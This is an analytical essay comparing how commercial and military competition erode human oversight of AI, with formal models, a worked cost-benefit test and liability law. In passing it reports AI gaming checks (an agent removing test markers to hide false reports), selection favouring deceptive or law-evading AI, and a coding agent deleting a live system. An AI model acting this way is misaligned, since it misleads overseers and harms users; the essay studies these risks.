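# Market and Battlefield Competition Compared as Pressures on Human Oversight of AI

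## What is compared and how competition can act on oversight

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a person's real ability to understand, approve, stop or reverse what the system does. Laws, company policies and military doctrine call for it because AI systems make errors that their designers did not foresee. But a person decides more slowly than a program, needs pay and training, and sometimes refuses. An organisation with rivals may decide that keeping the person would put it at too great a disadvantage.

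Companies and armed forces both have rivals, and warnings about an "AI race" usually cover both. The two differ in who suffers from an error, how soon anyone learns of it, and what happens to the people in charge. It is an open question whether these differences make one more likely than the other to give up human oversight. The answer could depend on conditions such as whether customers can see a product fail.

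### Oversight and four ways to lose it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. But a mechanism such as a stop button does little for someone who cannot tell when to use it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) therefore defines a human overseer as someone prepared for the task and in a position to watch the system consciously and step in, so that the risk falls substantially. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), the overseer needs causal power (the means to change or halt the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge to judge it), self-control (the ability to act on that judgement) and fitting intentions. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, reprinted in *On the Complexities of Testing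 for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while these are in use. The Act does not cover systems built solely for military purposes.

A human check is one particular point at which a person must approve an AI system's action or can halt it. If the check exists on paper but leaves the person too little time, information or authority to catch errors, the oversight is nominal. An organisation can lose real oversight in four ways:

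- It abolishes the check. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code used to ask before running a command or changing a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, but in August 2026 the company made automated review the default on most of its subscription plans. In Libya in March 2020, a drone probably attacked retreating forces with no human oversight, according to Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.
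- It cuts the time. In the 2010 Flash Crash, trading algorithms reacting to one another wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Israeli officers told reporters that they spent about twenty seconds approving some targets in Gaza.
- It cuts the information. Boeing, in a hurry to match Airbus, put an automatic stabilising system into an airliner with too little testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. A soldier whose weapon skipped its trials has the same handicap, and in January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), the former Department of Defense, put test and evaluation on a list of areas where officials must eliminate "blockers".
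- It ignores the warnings. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Code, people shown dangerous commands for approval stopped only 143 of 1,053, as the software site Hyrax reported. Soviet procedure in 1983 was to treat a satellite alarm as a real attack, whatever the officer on watch thought; Stanislav Petrov judged one such alarm false, kept it from his superiors and was right.

Claude Code's automated reviewer, however, stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands, while people stopped 13.6%. People blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of prompts in ordinary use. So the check the company removed was already largely nominal, and on this test users were safer without it. Yet the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. People seem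 to oversee tolerably well when they have something worth reading, but badly when they must approve prompts all day.

Dropping a human check therefore reduces safety only if it reduces the real ability to catch errors. There was also a commercial reason for the change. Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This is only a rough measure of how much the check had slowed them, because faster teams may have been the first to switch. Mitchell and colleagues worry about the longer run, reviving the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that operators get less practice as machines do more, and so cope worse when the machines fail.

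### The organisations

This comparison involves four kinds of organisation. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build AI. Many more companies use it, including Adobe and Gusto, which already run Claude Code's auto mode by default. Armed forces use AI for planning, intelligence and choosing targets, and increasingly in weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Contractors belong to both the market and the battlefield. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* describes how Salesforce, best known for software that manages customer records, won a ten-year, $5.6 billion contract to supply AI-enabled systems to the US Army.

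The military side does not necessarily have fewer rules than the market side. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), industry practitioners mostly described human approval as temporary. One, speaking of the energy business, expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. In the one defence case, national law required human responsibility for lethal decisions, which ruled out a similar release however good the technology became. One case is little evidence about armed forces in general, but it does show that a legal rule can keep a check in place after the engineering reasons for it have weakened.

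### How selection works on organisations

Competition acts on oversight through selection, which can happen without anyone intending the result. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for selection, and organisations can meet all three. First, their practices vary. For example, one firm has an employee approve each refund that its AI agent proposes, while another lets the agent pay refunds without approval. Second, practices persist because people write them into manuals, contracts and software defaults. Third, some practices bring more success than others, so the organisations using them grow or other organisations copy them. The selection environment is the set of conditions that determine which organisations, products or practices survive and spread. The firm that requires approval may win if customers punish wrong refunds, but the firm that doesn't may win if customers care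 only about speed.

Biologists express this in the Price equation, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives for biological evolution before turning to a separate model of AI. Nothing in the equation is peculiar to living things, so it can describe organisations too. Let z be 1 for an organisation that keeps the check and 0 for one that does not, and let f be its growth over some period. Then:

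change in average z = Cov(f / average f, z) + average change in z inside organisations

The first term, a covariance, is negative when organisations without the check grow faster. The second covers organisations that change their own practice. In an invented example, ten firms start at equal size, five with the check and five without, and those without it grow to be 10% larger than the others. The share of business under a human check falls from 50% to 47.6%. If one of the five firms with the check also drops it, the share falls to 38.1%. That firm's decision lowers the share by 9.5 percentage points, about four times the 2.4 points lost through the difference in growth.

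Three mechanisms hide in those two terms, and they need different things to work.

Selection by failure works only if organisations that fail shrink or disappear. It can favour caution. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, gives the example of the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which exposed serious security failures and led to legal settlements that helped to bankrupt Pan Am. This mechanism is slow for armed forces because most rarely fight a war they could lose outright.

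An organization only needs to see a rival succeed to imitate it deliberately. Such imitation is quick, but it can mislead, because a company can see that a competitor ships its software sooner without seeing the errors that the competitor now misses.

Leaders can order a change because of what they believe a rival will do, without any evidence that the change works. For example, the Department of War's January memorandum describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and holds that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs that of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want. It requires suppliers to make their newest models available to the forces within 30 days of public release. Its argument rests on the pace of commercial AI and the prospect of adversaries catching up, and it cites no defeat that faster adoption would have prevented. Companies also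 act on expectations about rivals. In 2023 a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that point about things they could fix later.

An order of this kind can also create its own selection environment. The department wants "market dynamics" to steer its AI budgets, with funding based on measures of use and mission impact. Inkstick objects that this rewards adoption and neglects reliability. The objection is somewhat unfair, since the document does ask for a measure of mission impact, but usage is far easier to count, and officials who must report every month will be tempted to count that instead.

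### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known argument that competition erodes oversight in both the market and the battlefield comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes two distinct claims.

The first concerns organisations. AI becomes cheaper, faster and more reliable than human labour at one task after another. People check its output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, managers remove the oversight "in the name of efficiency". They give the AI larger and vaguer tasks, then control of bank accounts, then the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that hold back lose ground to competitors.

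Hendrycks's second claim is that the AI systems that spread most will tend to be "selfish", meaning that they behave in ways that spread them at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will often do better and find more users.

Hendrycks and colleagues apply this to both arenas in their *Overview*. In war, AI speeds up combat, which leaves commanders less time to decide, so they delegate more to AI. Fear of defeat adds to the pressure. Leaders who see a 99% chance of losing a war without some dangerous system may accept a 10% chance of human extinction with it. These percentages are hypothetical, and the argument depends heavily on them, because few real choices between keeping and dropping a human check carry a risk of defeat close to 99%. In business, the pressure comes from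 the hurry to be first. Ford planned the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Union Carbide's subsidiary in Bhopal let maintenance and training deteriorate as profits fell, before the gas leak of 1984 killed thousands.

These cases show that competition can push out safeguards. Neither involved AI, and because Hendrycks and colleagues chose them for their bad outcomes, they cannot show how often this happens. They do hint at a difference between the arenas. A jury held Ford liable, and the stock market recovered quickly from the Flash Crash, but a "flash war", in which automated forces strike back at each other's errors before anyone can step in, might leave nothing to recover. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the market and the battlefield as two examples of one process and do not ask which is more dangerous.

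### Breeders, and a missing model

The economist Tyler Cowen responded in April 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that an argument with such large conclusions should come with a formal model, of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics. He wanted the model to include two simple facts: people keep and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs should evolve to please, and people can set terms for an AI as they do for an employee and stop investing in one that shirks.

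Boudry and Friederich, both philosophers, develop the first point into a fuller objection. They argue that Lewontin's conditions are minimal and that dog breeding meets them just as life in the wild does. Breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs by deciding which ones reproduce. The step from "selection will occur" to "selfish AI will win" holds only for blind selection, and AI developers decide which systems to train, release and withdraw. Competition need not undermine this control. Airlines compete hard, yet flying became much safer because passengers cared about safety and regulators and courts enforced it.

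Hendrycks anticipated the objection. He replies that people under competitive pressure choose what keeps them competitive, so their control is largely nominal, and that if one developer selects for restraint, another will select for performance and win. This is a fair description of some markets but a poor one of aviation, where the choices that kept airlines competitive were often the safe ones.

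The breeder objection weakens the claim about selfish AI much more than the claim about oversight, because people can relax their oversight of an AI that isn't selfish. A farmer who breeds a gentle dog may stop locking the gate because the dog is gentle. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI, found that as agents prove useful, operators review their work less critically and hand over authority they never meant to give. The paper also cites a failure that can be explained without selfishness. In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services coding agent was given a routine bug fix and responded by deleting and rebuilding the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

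Boudry and Friederich concede that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An armed force that selects AI for lethality has complete control over how the AI is bred, but the resulting AI is still lethal. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources would be a grave danger.

Formal models of the kind Cowen requested now exist, and in them the outcome depends on what people can observe. In Harris's model, humans decide how much computing power each AI's descendants receive. If deceiving the human evaluators adds to the success an AI gets from real ability, selection produces both ability and deception. Harris suggests basing rewards on performance in objective tasks instead of human impressions. That helps only if the tasks are well chosen. In an example from *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), an agent got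 a perfect score by removing the markers that testers used to detect its false reports.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, give an exact condition for selection to favour AI systems that fully serve humans. Serving humans takes up a fraction c of the resources that a system could spend on spreading. Humans reward systems with a bonus B, measured against the same resources, and they reward the right kind of system with accuracy s. Let r = 2s − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. The condition is that people do better than guessing and rB ≥ c. If c is 0.2 and accuracy is 90%, a bonus of 0.25 is enough. At 60% accuracy, the bonus must be 1, which equals all the resources that the system could spend on spreading. At 50%, no bonus works. Lo and Zhao add that judging well takes effort while everyone shares the benefit, so people are tempted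 to leave the judging to others.

The model is about AI systems, but it is also a useful analogy for the organisations that use them. For example, a hospital that pays for careful human review gains no market advantage if patients cannot tell it from a careless competitor. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the human check more directly. In its model, human supervision of AI is unstable because AI systems come to do more work than people can verify, and because automating junior work removes the training that produces expert supervisors. Better tools for inspecting AI can slow this by making verification easier.

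Hendrycks's argument therefore holds in a weaker and more useful form. Competition selects among practices, including human checks, and can remove a check that everyone involved would prefer to keep. Whether it does depends on who selects, what they can see, and what happens to them if they are wrong.

### Four differences between the arenas

Liability and customer feedback return some of the harm from a company's error to the company, because an injured customer can sue, complain or buy elsewhere. A civilian hit by a mistaken air strike is not a customer of the military that carried it out. However, an army whose AI misfires may lose its own soldiers.

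Contests also differ in how often they repeat. A company that loses a sale because its human check took too long can try again the next day, and its managers can learn whether the check was worth the delay. A commander may get only one engagement, and a state may fight only one war. Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of defeat with extinction makes sense only where one contest might decide everything.

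Armed forces hide how their systems work and how they fail, which blocks outside criticism but also makes a rival's shortcuts harder to copy. Companies keep secrets too, but people who use their products can test them. Military systems are also harder to test because the conditions that matter most include an opponent who is trying to make the system fail.

The last difference is in personal liability. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Company managers face no exact equivalent, although directors and officers have legal duties of their own. Command responsibility could give a commander a strong personal reason to keep a human check even when it takes extra time. Hendrycks and colleagues fear instead that commanders will escape blame by pointing to a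 machine failure.

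## Rival answers and a test for comparing them

Writers who compare armed forces with companies disagree about which of these differences matters most. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues in detail that armed forces are worse. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. He thinks commanders have unusually good reasons to be careful. Much of the disagreement arises because the two men have different errors in mind.

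### The case that armed forces are worse

Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, begins with why civilian organizations are cautious about adopting AI. Profitable companies hesitate to change processes that work, especially where failure is expensive. His main example is health care, which has some of the most mature AI tools but uses few of them. Doctors distrust systems they cannot inspect, and a doctor who relies on AI advice outside standard practice may be liable for any resulting harm. Sullivan argues that these same factors are weak in armed forces or even speed up adoption.

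One reason is rivalry, because war rewards even a small advantage in speed or precision. Planners don't know exactly what an adversary's AI can do, so they prepare for the worst and field systems early. Classified purchasing and "urgent needs" authorisations make this easier. Military exercises that make too little use of AI may even lose funding under the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. Sullivan sees no equivalent in the private sector, where each firm decides for itself when to adopt a technology, but a chief executive can order staff within a large firm to use AI in much the same way.

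Sullivan's second reason is that other people bear the consequences. Taxpayers pay for weapons projects that fail, and successful projects may harm civilians. He reports that AI tools raised the number of targets the Israeli military identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day, roughly 700 times as many. The law of armed conflict requires militaries to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage one strike at a time, so total civilian deaths could rise enormously even if every strike was lawful.

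Sullivan's Ukrainian example is less convincing. Brave1, a government-backed technology accelerator, invites foreign companies to test their weapons at the front, and he counts the danger to Ukrainian soldiers and civilians as a risk that falls on others. That is true for the manufacturers, but Ukraine's army loses its own soldiers when a weapon fails. The example therefore shows companies passing risk to an army more than an army passing it to outsiders.

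Secrecy is the third reason. If a chatbot invents a legal citation, the judge notices, and a job applicant can sue if a hiring program treats them unfairly. After a military strike, nobody may ever establish who was in the building. Military researchers attributed about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, and Sullivan adds that commanders face pressure to record doubtful decisions as correct. Classification keeps the data from outside experts, and the state secrets privilege, which lets the US government withhold evidence from a court, obstructs lawsuits.

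This is a strong argument about the speed of adoption, but adoption is different from oversight. A hospital's refusal of an AI tool doesn't show how carefully its doctors would check one they had accepted. Health care is also one of the most cautious civilian industries. Software would have been a harder comparison for Sullivan, because users of Claude Code readily approve its permission prompts.

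Küsters and Conradie (2026) note in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that the United States and Israel both give a person formal authority to approve or veto each target that an AI system proposes. But the arrangements make real control unlikely, because people short of time rely on the machine, and language models produce fluent, confident prose even when they are wrong. Küsters and Conradie cite an estimate by Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University that only about 90% of the targets identified in Gaza were legitimate. If so, someone reviewing a hundred of them should have rejected about ten. The evidence on how these reviews worked comes largely from investigative reporting, and Sullivan himself calls the true performance of the Israeli systems unknown. But Küsters and Conradie argue persuasively that ignorance is no excuse, because researchers had described how people tend to over-trust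 machines years before these systems went into use.

### What slow civilian adoption does and does not promise

Sullivan's title is a reply to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners saw little gain from electric power for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and their work around it. Where errors have serious consequences, safety concerns slow the process further. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to expand real-world driving in stages, each only as far as safety allowed.

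Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of this forecast. Sullivan quotes their statement that it has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis" and treats the exception as support for his own view. The exception is consistent with his view, but their essay doesn't argue that armed forces will oversee AI worse than companies do.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that where a person must approve every AI decision, the person will usually become a rubber stamp or the product will lose to a less safe one. They regard requiring such approval as an extreme form of oversight and put more hope in other forms. If adoption is as slow as they forecast, companies will have time to design better oversight, but slow adoption does not give them a reason to keep any particular check.

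AI has improved quickly since the essay appeared, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now put more weight on that in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast, but they still think that people and organisations, which change slowly, will determine how quickly it has effects.

### The case for military caution

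Horowitz argues that armed forces want weapons that work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) points out that a system with serious safety flaws by definition does not work well. Armed forces also like full control of their weapons, especially those that can cause mass destruction, so they have strong incentives to keep some control in human hands and to train operators to question the machine. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with the journalist Jordan Schneider, he adds that commanders and operators may live or die by how well a weapon performs, which gives them every reason to make sure it works.

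Horowitz's claims are narrower than they first sound. His article is about nuclear weapons, and he argues that a state is less likely to automate in dangerous ways the more confident it is in its second-strike capability, meaning that its nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate. A state that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes of a war may think it has no time for a human decision. He also admits that Russia, which has described an uncrewed underwater vehicle carrying nuclear weapons, is a large exception to the general preference for control. He expects friction between officers who distrust unproven technology and governments that want it quickly.

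In the Schneider interview, Horowitz is fairly relaxed about drone swarms and more worried about generals using decision-support systems, software that recommends actions to a person who formally decides. Armed forces already use such systems. One, the Maven Smart System, gathers intelligence into a dashboard for senior commanders. Soldiers in the field have procedures, training and incentives that help them judge when to distrust a weapon, but Horowitz doubts that senior leaders always have such safeguards.

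Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has less confidence in the same incentives. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he agrees that armed forces want reliable systems and effective control of their own troops. But he sees this as a counterweight to the real danger that they will cut testing short to field AI before a rival does, most of all in wartime.

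Armed forces also tolerate accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly 32% of all deaths in the forces. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, crashed four times during development and killed 30 service members. Under time pressure, the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect that later caused one of the crashes, killing 19. The programme continued even though the dead were the military's own people, whom it had strong reason to protect.

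Slow bureaucracy is no safeguard either, because armed forces can be slow to adopt a technology and still skip the tests that would reveal its faults. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that senior US officers generally want a human in control, although official policy does not require one in every decision. He expects strong competitive pressure to remove people from control in some kinds of combat, and thinks that what works on the battlefield will decide whether this happens. The Center for a New American Security, the research institute where he works, says the basic reason for this pressure is that armed forces do not want to field weapons inferior to a competitor's (CNAS 2021).

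Scharre does not think this pressure is unique to war. He suggests that the rush to market may also have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots. He sees more of a difference between markets and war in the available remedies. After events like the Flash Crash, financial regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, but no authority above states can impose a pause on two armies.

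### The commercial side as the source

It is harder to find anyone who argues outright that the market is worse. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, comes closest in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). The institute notes that US nuclear researchers devised the first formal methods of risk analysis during the Cold War, and that defence systems must meet safety standards tied to established limits on risk. It argues that AI companies, whose own safety practices are looser, are weakening those standards as the armed forces adopt their models.

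On this account, the damage starts in the market and spreads to the battlefield. That is plausible for models built for the public and later sold to armed forces. But the AI Now Institute also blames talk of an arms race for the rush to deploy, and the looser standards can't do any harm until officials who want speed accept them. The argument describes one way one arena can affect the other, but it doesn't settle which would drop a human check sooner on its own.

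Hendrycks regards the market and the battlefield as alike. Earlier research had found that people take more risks when they compete and when others bear part of the harm. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) examines when this effect is strong and when it is weak, which is a better question than which arena is worse. It considers how much performance an actor gives up for safety and whether the actor is ahead or behind in the race. The paper is about states, but one can ask the same questions about an insurance company.

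### A test for one human check

Suppose an organisation must decide whether a person should approve each decision its AI system makes. Each review costs the organisation c in pay for the reviewer's time. A rival may also get ahead during the review, and the delay cost d is the money the organisation expects to lose as a result.

In return, the reviewer sometimes prevents a harmful error. If e is the chance that a machine decision contains such an error and h is the share of these errors that the reviewer catches, the chance that a review prevents one is e × h. At e = 0.01 and h = 0.5, that chance is 1 in 200.

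What the organisation saves each time is usually less than the harm. Let L be the harm to other people. Only part of it comes back to the organisation through lawsuits, fines or lost trade, and that part, as a fraction of L, is the cost share a. The organisation may also suffer an own loss, M, such as a customer, a munition or its own soldiers. One prevented error thus saves it a × L + M. Finally, a manager or commander may expect to avoid some punishment by keeping the check. This is the personal penalty S, averaged over all decisions. The organisation gains by keeping the check when:

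e × h × (a × L + M) + S > c + d

Two invented cases illustrate this. In the first, an insurer's AI system decides claims and makes a harmful error in one in a hundred. In the second, an army's system proposes strike targets and is wrong about one in ten, which matches Dorsey's estimate for Gaza. Nobody in either organisation expects to be punished personally.

| Term | Meaning | Insurance claim | Strike | Question that decides its size |
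|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | Chance of a harmful machine error | 0.01 | 0.1 | What do secrecy and testing allow people to learn? |
| h | Share of errors the human catches | 0.5 | 0.3 | What do secrecy and testing allow people to learn? |
| L | Harm to others | $20,000 | $10 million | Who suffers the harm? |
| a | Cost share | 0.8 | 0.001 | Who pays for harm, and whose complaints count? |
| M | Own loss | $200 | $50,000 | Who pays for harm, and whose complaints count? |
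| S | Personal penalty | $0 | $0 | What do commanders and company officers personally risk? |
| c | Reviewer's cost | $15 | $50 | What do reviewers earn, and how long does each review take? |
| d | Delay cost | $5 | $5,000 | Does the contest repeat, or does one encounter decide it? |

For the insurance claim, the left side is 0.01 × 0.5 × (0.8 × $20,000 + $200), or $81. This exceeds the $20 on the right side, so the insurer keeps the human check. For the strike, the left side is 0.1 × 0.3 × (0.001 × $10 million + $50,000), or $1,800. This is less than the $5,050 on the right side, so the army drops the check.

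The army drops the check even though its machine errs ten times as often and does 500 times as much harm with each error. If the army bore all the harm, the check would be worth $301,500 per strike, about sixty times what it costs. But the army bears only 0.1% of the harm, so it has little reason to care about it. It would keep the check once its share, a, passed about 1.2%. So Sullivan's point about who bears the costs can by itself determine whether the army keeps the check, and far less than full compensation would be enough to change an army's incentives.

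Horowitz's argument concerns a different term, M, which is large when weapons fail the people who use them. With the other terms unchanged, the army keeps the check once its own loss exceeds about $158,000. If the typical error killed one of its soldiers, and the army valued that loss at $1 million, the check would be worth $30,300. An army could therefore be very careful with a drone that might attack its own base and careless with a target list whose errors kill strangers, in which case Sullivan and Horowitz would both be right. A large M may not be enough, though, since in the V-22 program a funding deadline apparently counted for more than the danger to the crews.

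Delay matters just as much. Even at a cost share of 0.1%, the army keeps the check if waiting costs less than $1,750. Waiting might cost less than that for a strike on a building, which will still be there in an hour, but not for a strike on a missile launcher that is about to fire. The Phalanx gun on a warship is an extreme case. According to Schneider's interview with Horowitz, an operator can switch the gun to automatic fire if too many missiles approach at once, because the ship could be lost if the operator paused to approve each shot. About 40 armed forces have had autonomous weapons of some kind since the 1980s, so militaries, though attached to human control, have long made exceptions when there is no time for it.

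Rivals can also change d. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asked in 2016 what the United States should do if its competitors' machines decided faster, "even if they're bad". An insurer faces a milder form of this pressure if a competitor starts paying claims instantly. In the invented case, the check would pay for itself until the delay cost rose from $5 to $66 a claim, so the insurer could withstand a good deal of this pressure.

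Even with high liability, the insurer gains from the check only if its reviewers' catch rate, h, is above about 12%. If they are so hurried that h falls to 0.05, the check is worth only $8 but costs $20, and the insurer does better without it. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, people's catch rate started above the break-even level but fell below it by the end of a long session. With reviewers like these, the insurer would gain from the check early in the day and lose money on it later.

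### Where the test can mislead

The $10 million in the strike example mainly represents human lives, and the figure is used only to show how the terms interact. The conclusion that an army "gains" by dropping the check does not justify dropping it, because people outside the army lose far more than the army gains.

The law may also forbid the trade. Horowitz stresses in the Schneider interview that commanders must distinguish lawful targets from civilians and keep expected harm proportionate, whatever weapon they use. A commander cannot legally skip a required precaution because it costs $5,050, and a regulator can order an insurer to have a person review refusals. In such cases, the gap between the two sides of the inequality measures the pressure to break the rule but does not predict that anyone will break it.

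Organisations act on their estimates of e and h, which are often wrong. Horowitz describes early "hype periods", in which people think a technology is better than it is and stop looking for its errors, and later "trust gaps", in which they think it is worse than it is. An insurer in a hype period might estimate the error rate at 0.1% when it is really 1%. It would then value the check at about $8 and drop the check, although the true value is $81. Nobody knows the accident rate of a new technology, and Scharre adds that organisations under pressure may distort their own view of the risk, as researchers have concluded about the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

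They can misjudge people as easily as machines. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from experience for keeping human judgement in close ground combat, and calls the temptation to remove it "real and growing". He commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an enemy position. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He had the training and equipment to make a good check but no independent information, so anyone estimating h from his training and equipment would have put it too high. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports while leaving the decision to him.

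An expected personal penalty, S, of $3,250 per strike would be enough to keep the army's check. But S falls on a person and the other terms fall on an organisation, so adding them together assumes that the person who decides cares equally about both. Worse, S may give a commander more reason to have a check than to make it a good one. Suppose that a quick glance at a target costs $30 in time and delay, catches no errors, and spares the commander $100 in expected punishment. The glance passes the test, but it is nominal oversight of the kind that Küsters and Conradie describe.

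The inequality also leaves out the good decisions that a reviewer wrongly stops, and it uses averages, which are a poor guide when a single mistake or delay could decide a war. Even so, rough estimates may be enough, because predicting what the invented army will do only requires knowing whether its cost share is well below or well above 1.2%.

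## Who pays for harm and whose complaints count

The invented insurer paid for 80% of the harm its errors did to other people, and the invented army paid for 0.1%. Real figures are hard to find, but court awards, fines and payments to bereaved families give a rough idea of them. With the other terms unchanged, the army keeps its human check once its share passes 1.2%, while the insurer needs 19%, because a wrongly refused claim does far less harm than a mistaken air strike. So a company can pay for much more of the harm than an army does and still have too little reason to keep the check.

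The cost share is the fraction of victims who make a claim, multiplied by the fraction of those claims that succeed and the fraction of the harm the organisation pays for when a claim succeeds. The first fraction is often the smallest.

### What the law charges companies

People injured by a company's AI system can usually sue the company for negligence. They have to show that it owed them a duty of care and caused the damage by failing to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand turned "reasonable care" into a formula. A company should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. By that rule, leaving out a human check is negligent when e × h × L > c + d. For the insurer, the left side is $100 and the right side is $20. A court that always applied the formula correctly would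 in effect set the cost share at 1.

Courts rarely know e or h, because the company holds the evidence. They also have little guidance on how careful an AI company must be. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that there are few American precedents, and that the developer and the user both shape what a model does, so each can blame the other. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. That is probably right, but a developer that ignored warnings has good reason to keep few records.

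Strict liability avoids some of this by making a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares it to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is liable for anyone the tiger hurts. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, would apply the version that American courts use for activities that remain dangerous however carefully people do them. A perfectly run negligence rule would in theory give a company just as much reason to keep a worthwhile check, but in practice strict liability gives more, because victims don't have to prove what a careful company would have done.

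The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. According to Inside Privacy, it now covers AI and other software, and the harm it covers includes psychological harm. Courts may presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. Developers update AI systems so often that many older systems will soon come under the new rules.

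Victims will benefit at different times, because each member state must first write the rules into its own law. Faegre Drinker's country-by-country survey, *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary had finished by June 2026. Germany was on track, while thirteen states, including France, Spain and Poland, had made no significant progress. Until a state acts, its citizens generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

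The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help someone whose insurer wrongly refused a claim. That person would have to rely on national rules about contracts and fault, which the Directive leaves in place. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps and the case for trying again.

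Some American proposals would expand AI developers' liability for harm, while others would limit it. The most ambitious is the draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The sponsors also promise civil penalties in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Congress has not passed the bill, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after passage. The CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). In Illinois, by contrast, *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) would shield developers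 from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report.

The SAFE AI Act's liability clause would make developers liable, but the company using a model often decides whether a person approves the model's actions. A retailer that lets an agent work unsupervised might even pay less for the harm it causes if victims sue the developer instead. Still, developers choose the default settings, so if Anthropic had to pay whenever Claude Code damaged an outsider's systems, it would have a financial reason to consider outsiders before changing a default.

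### What three companies paid

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

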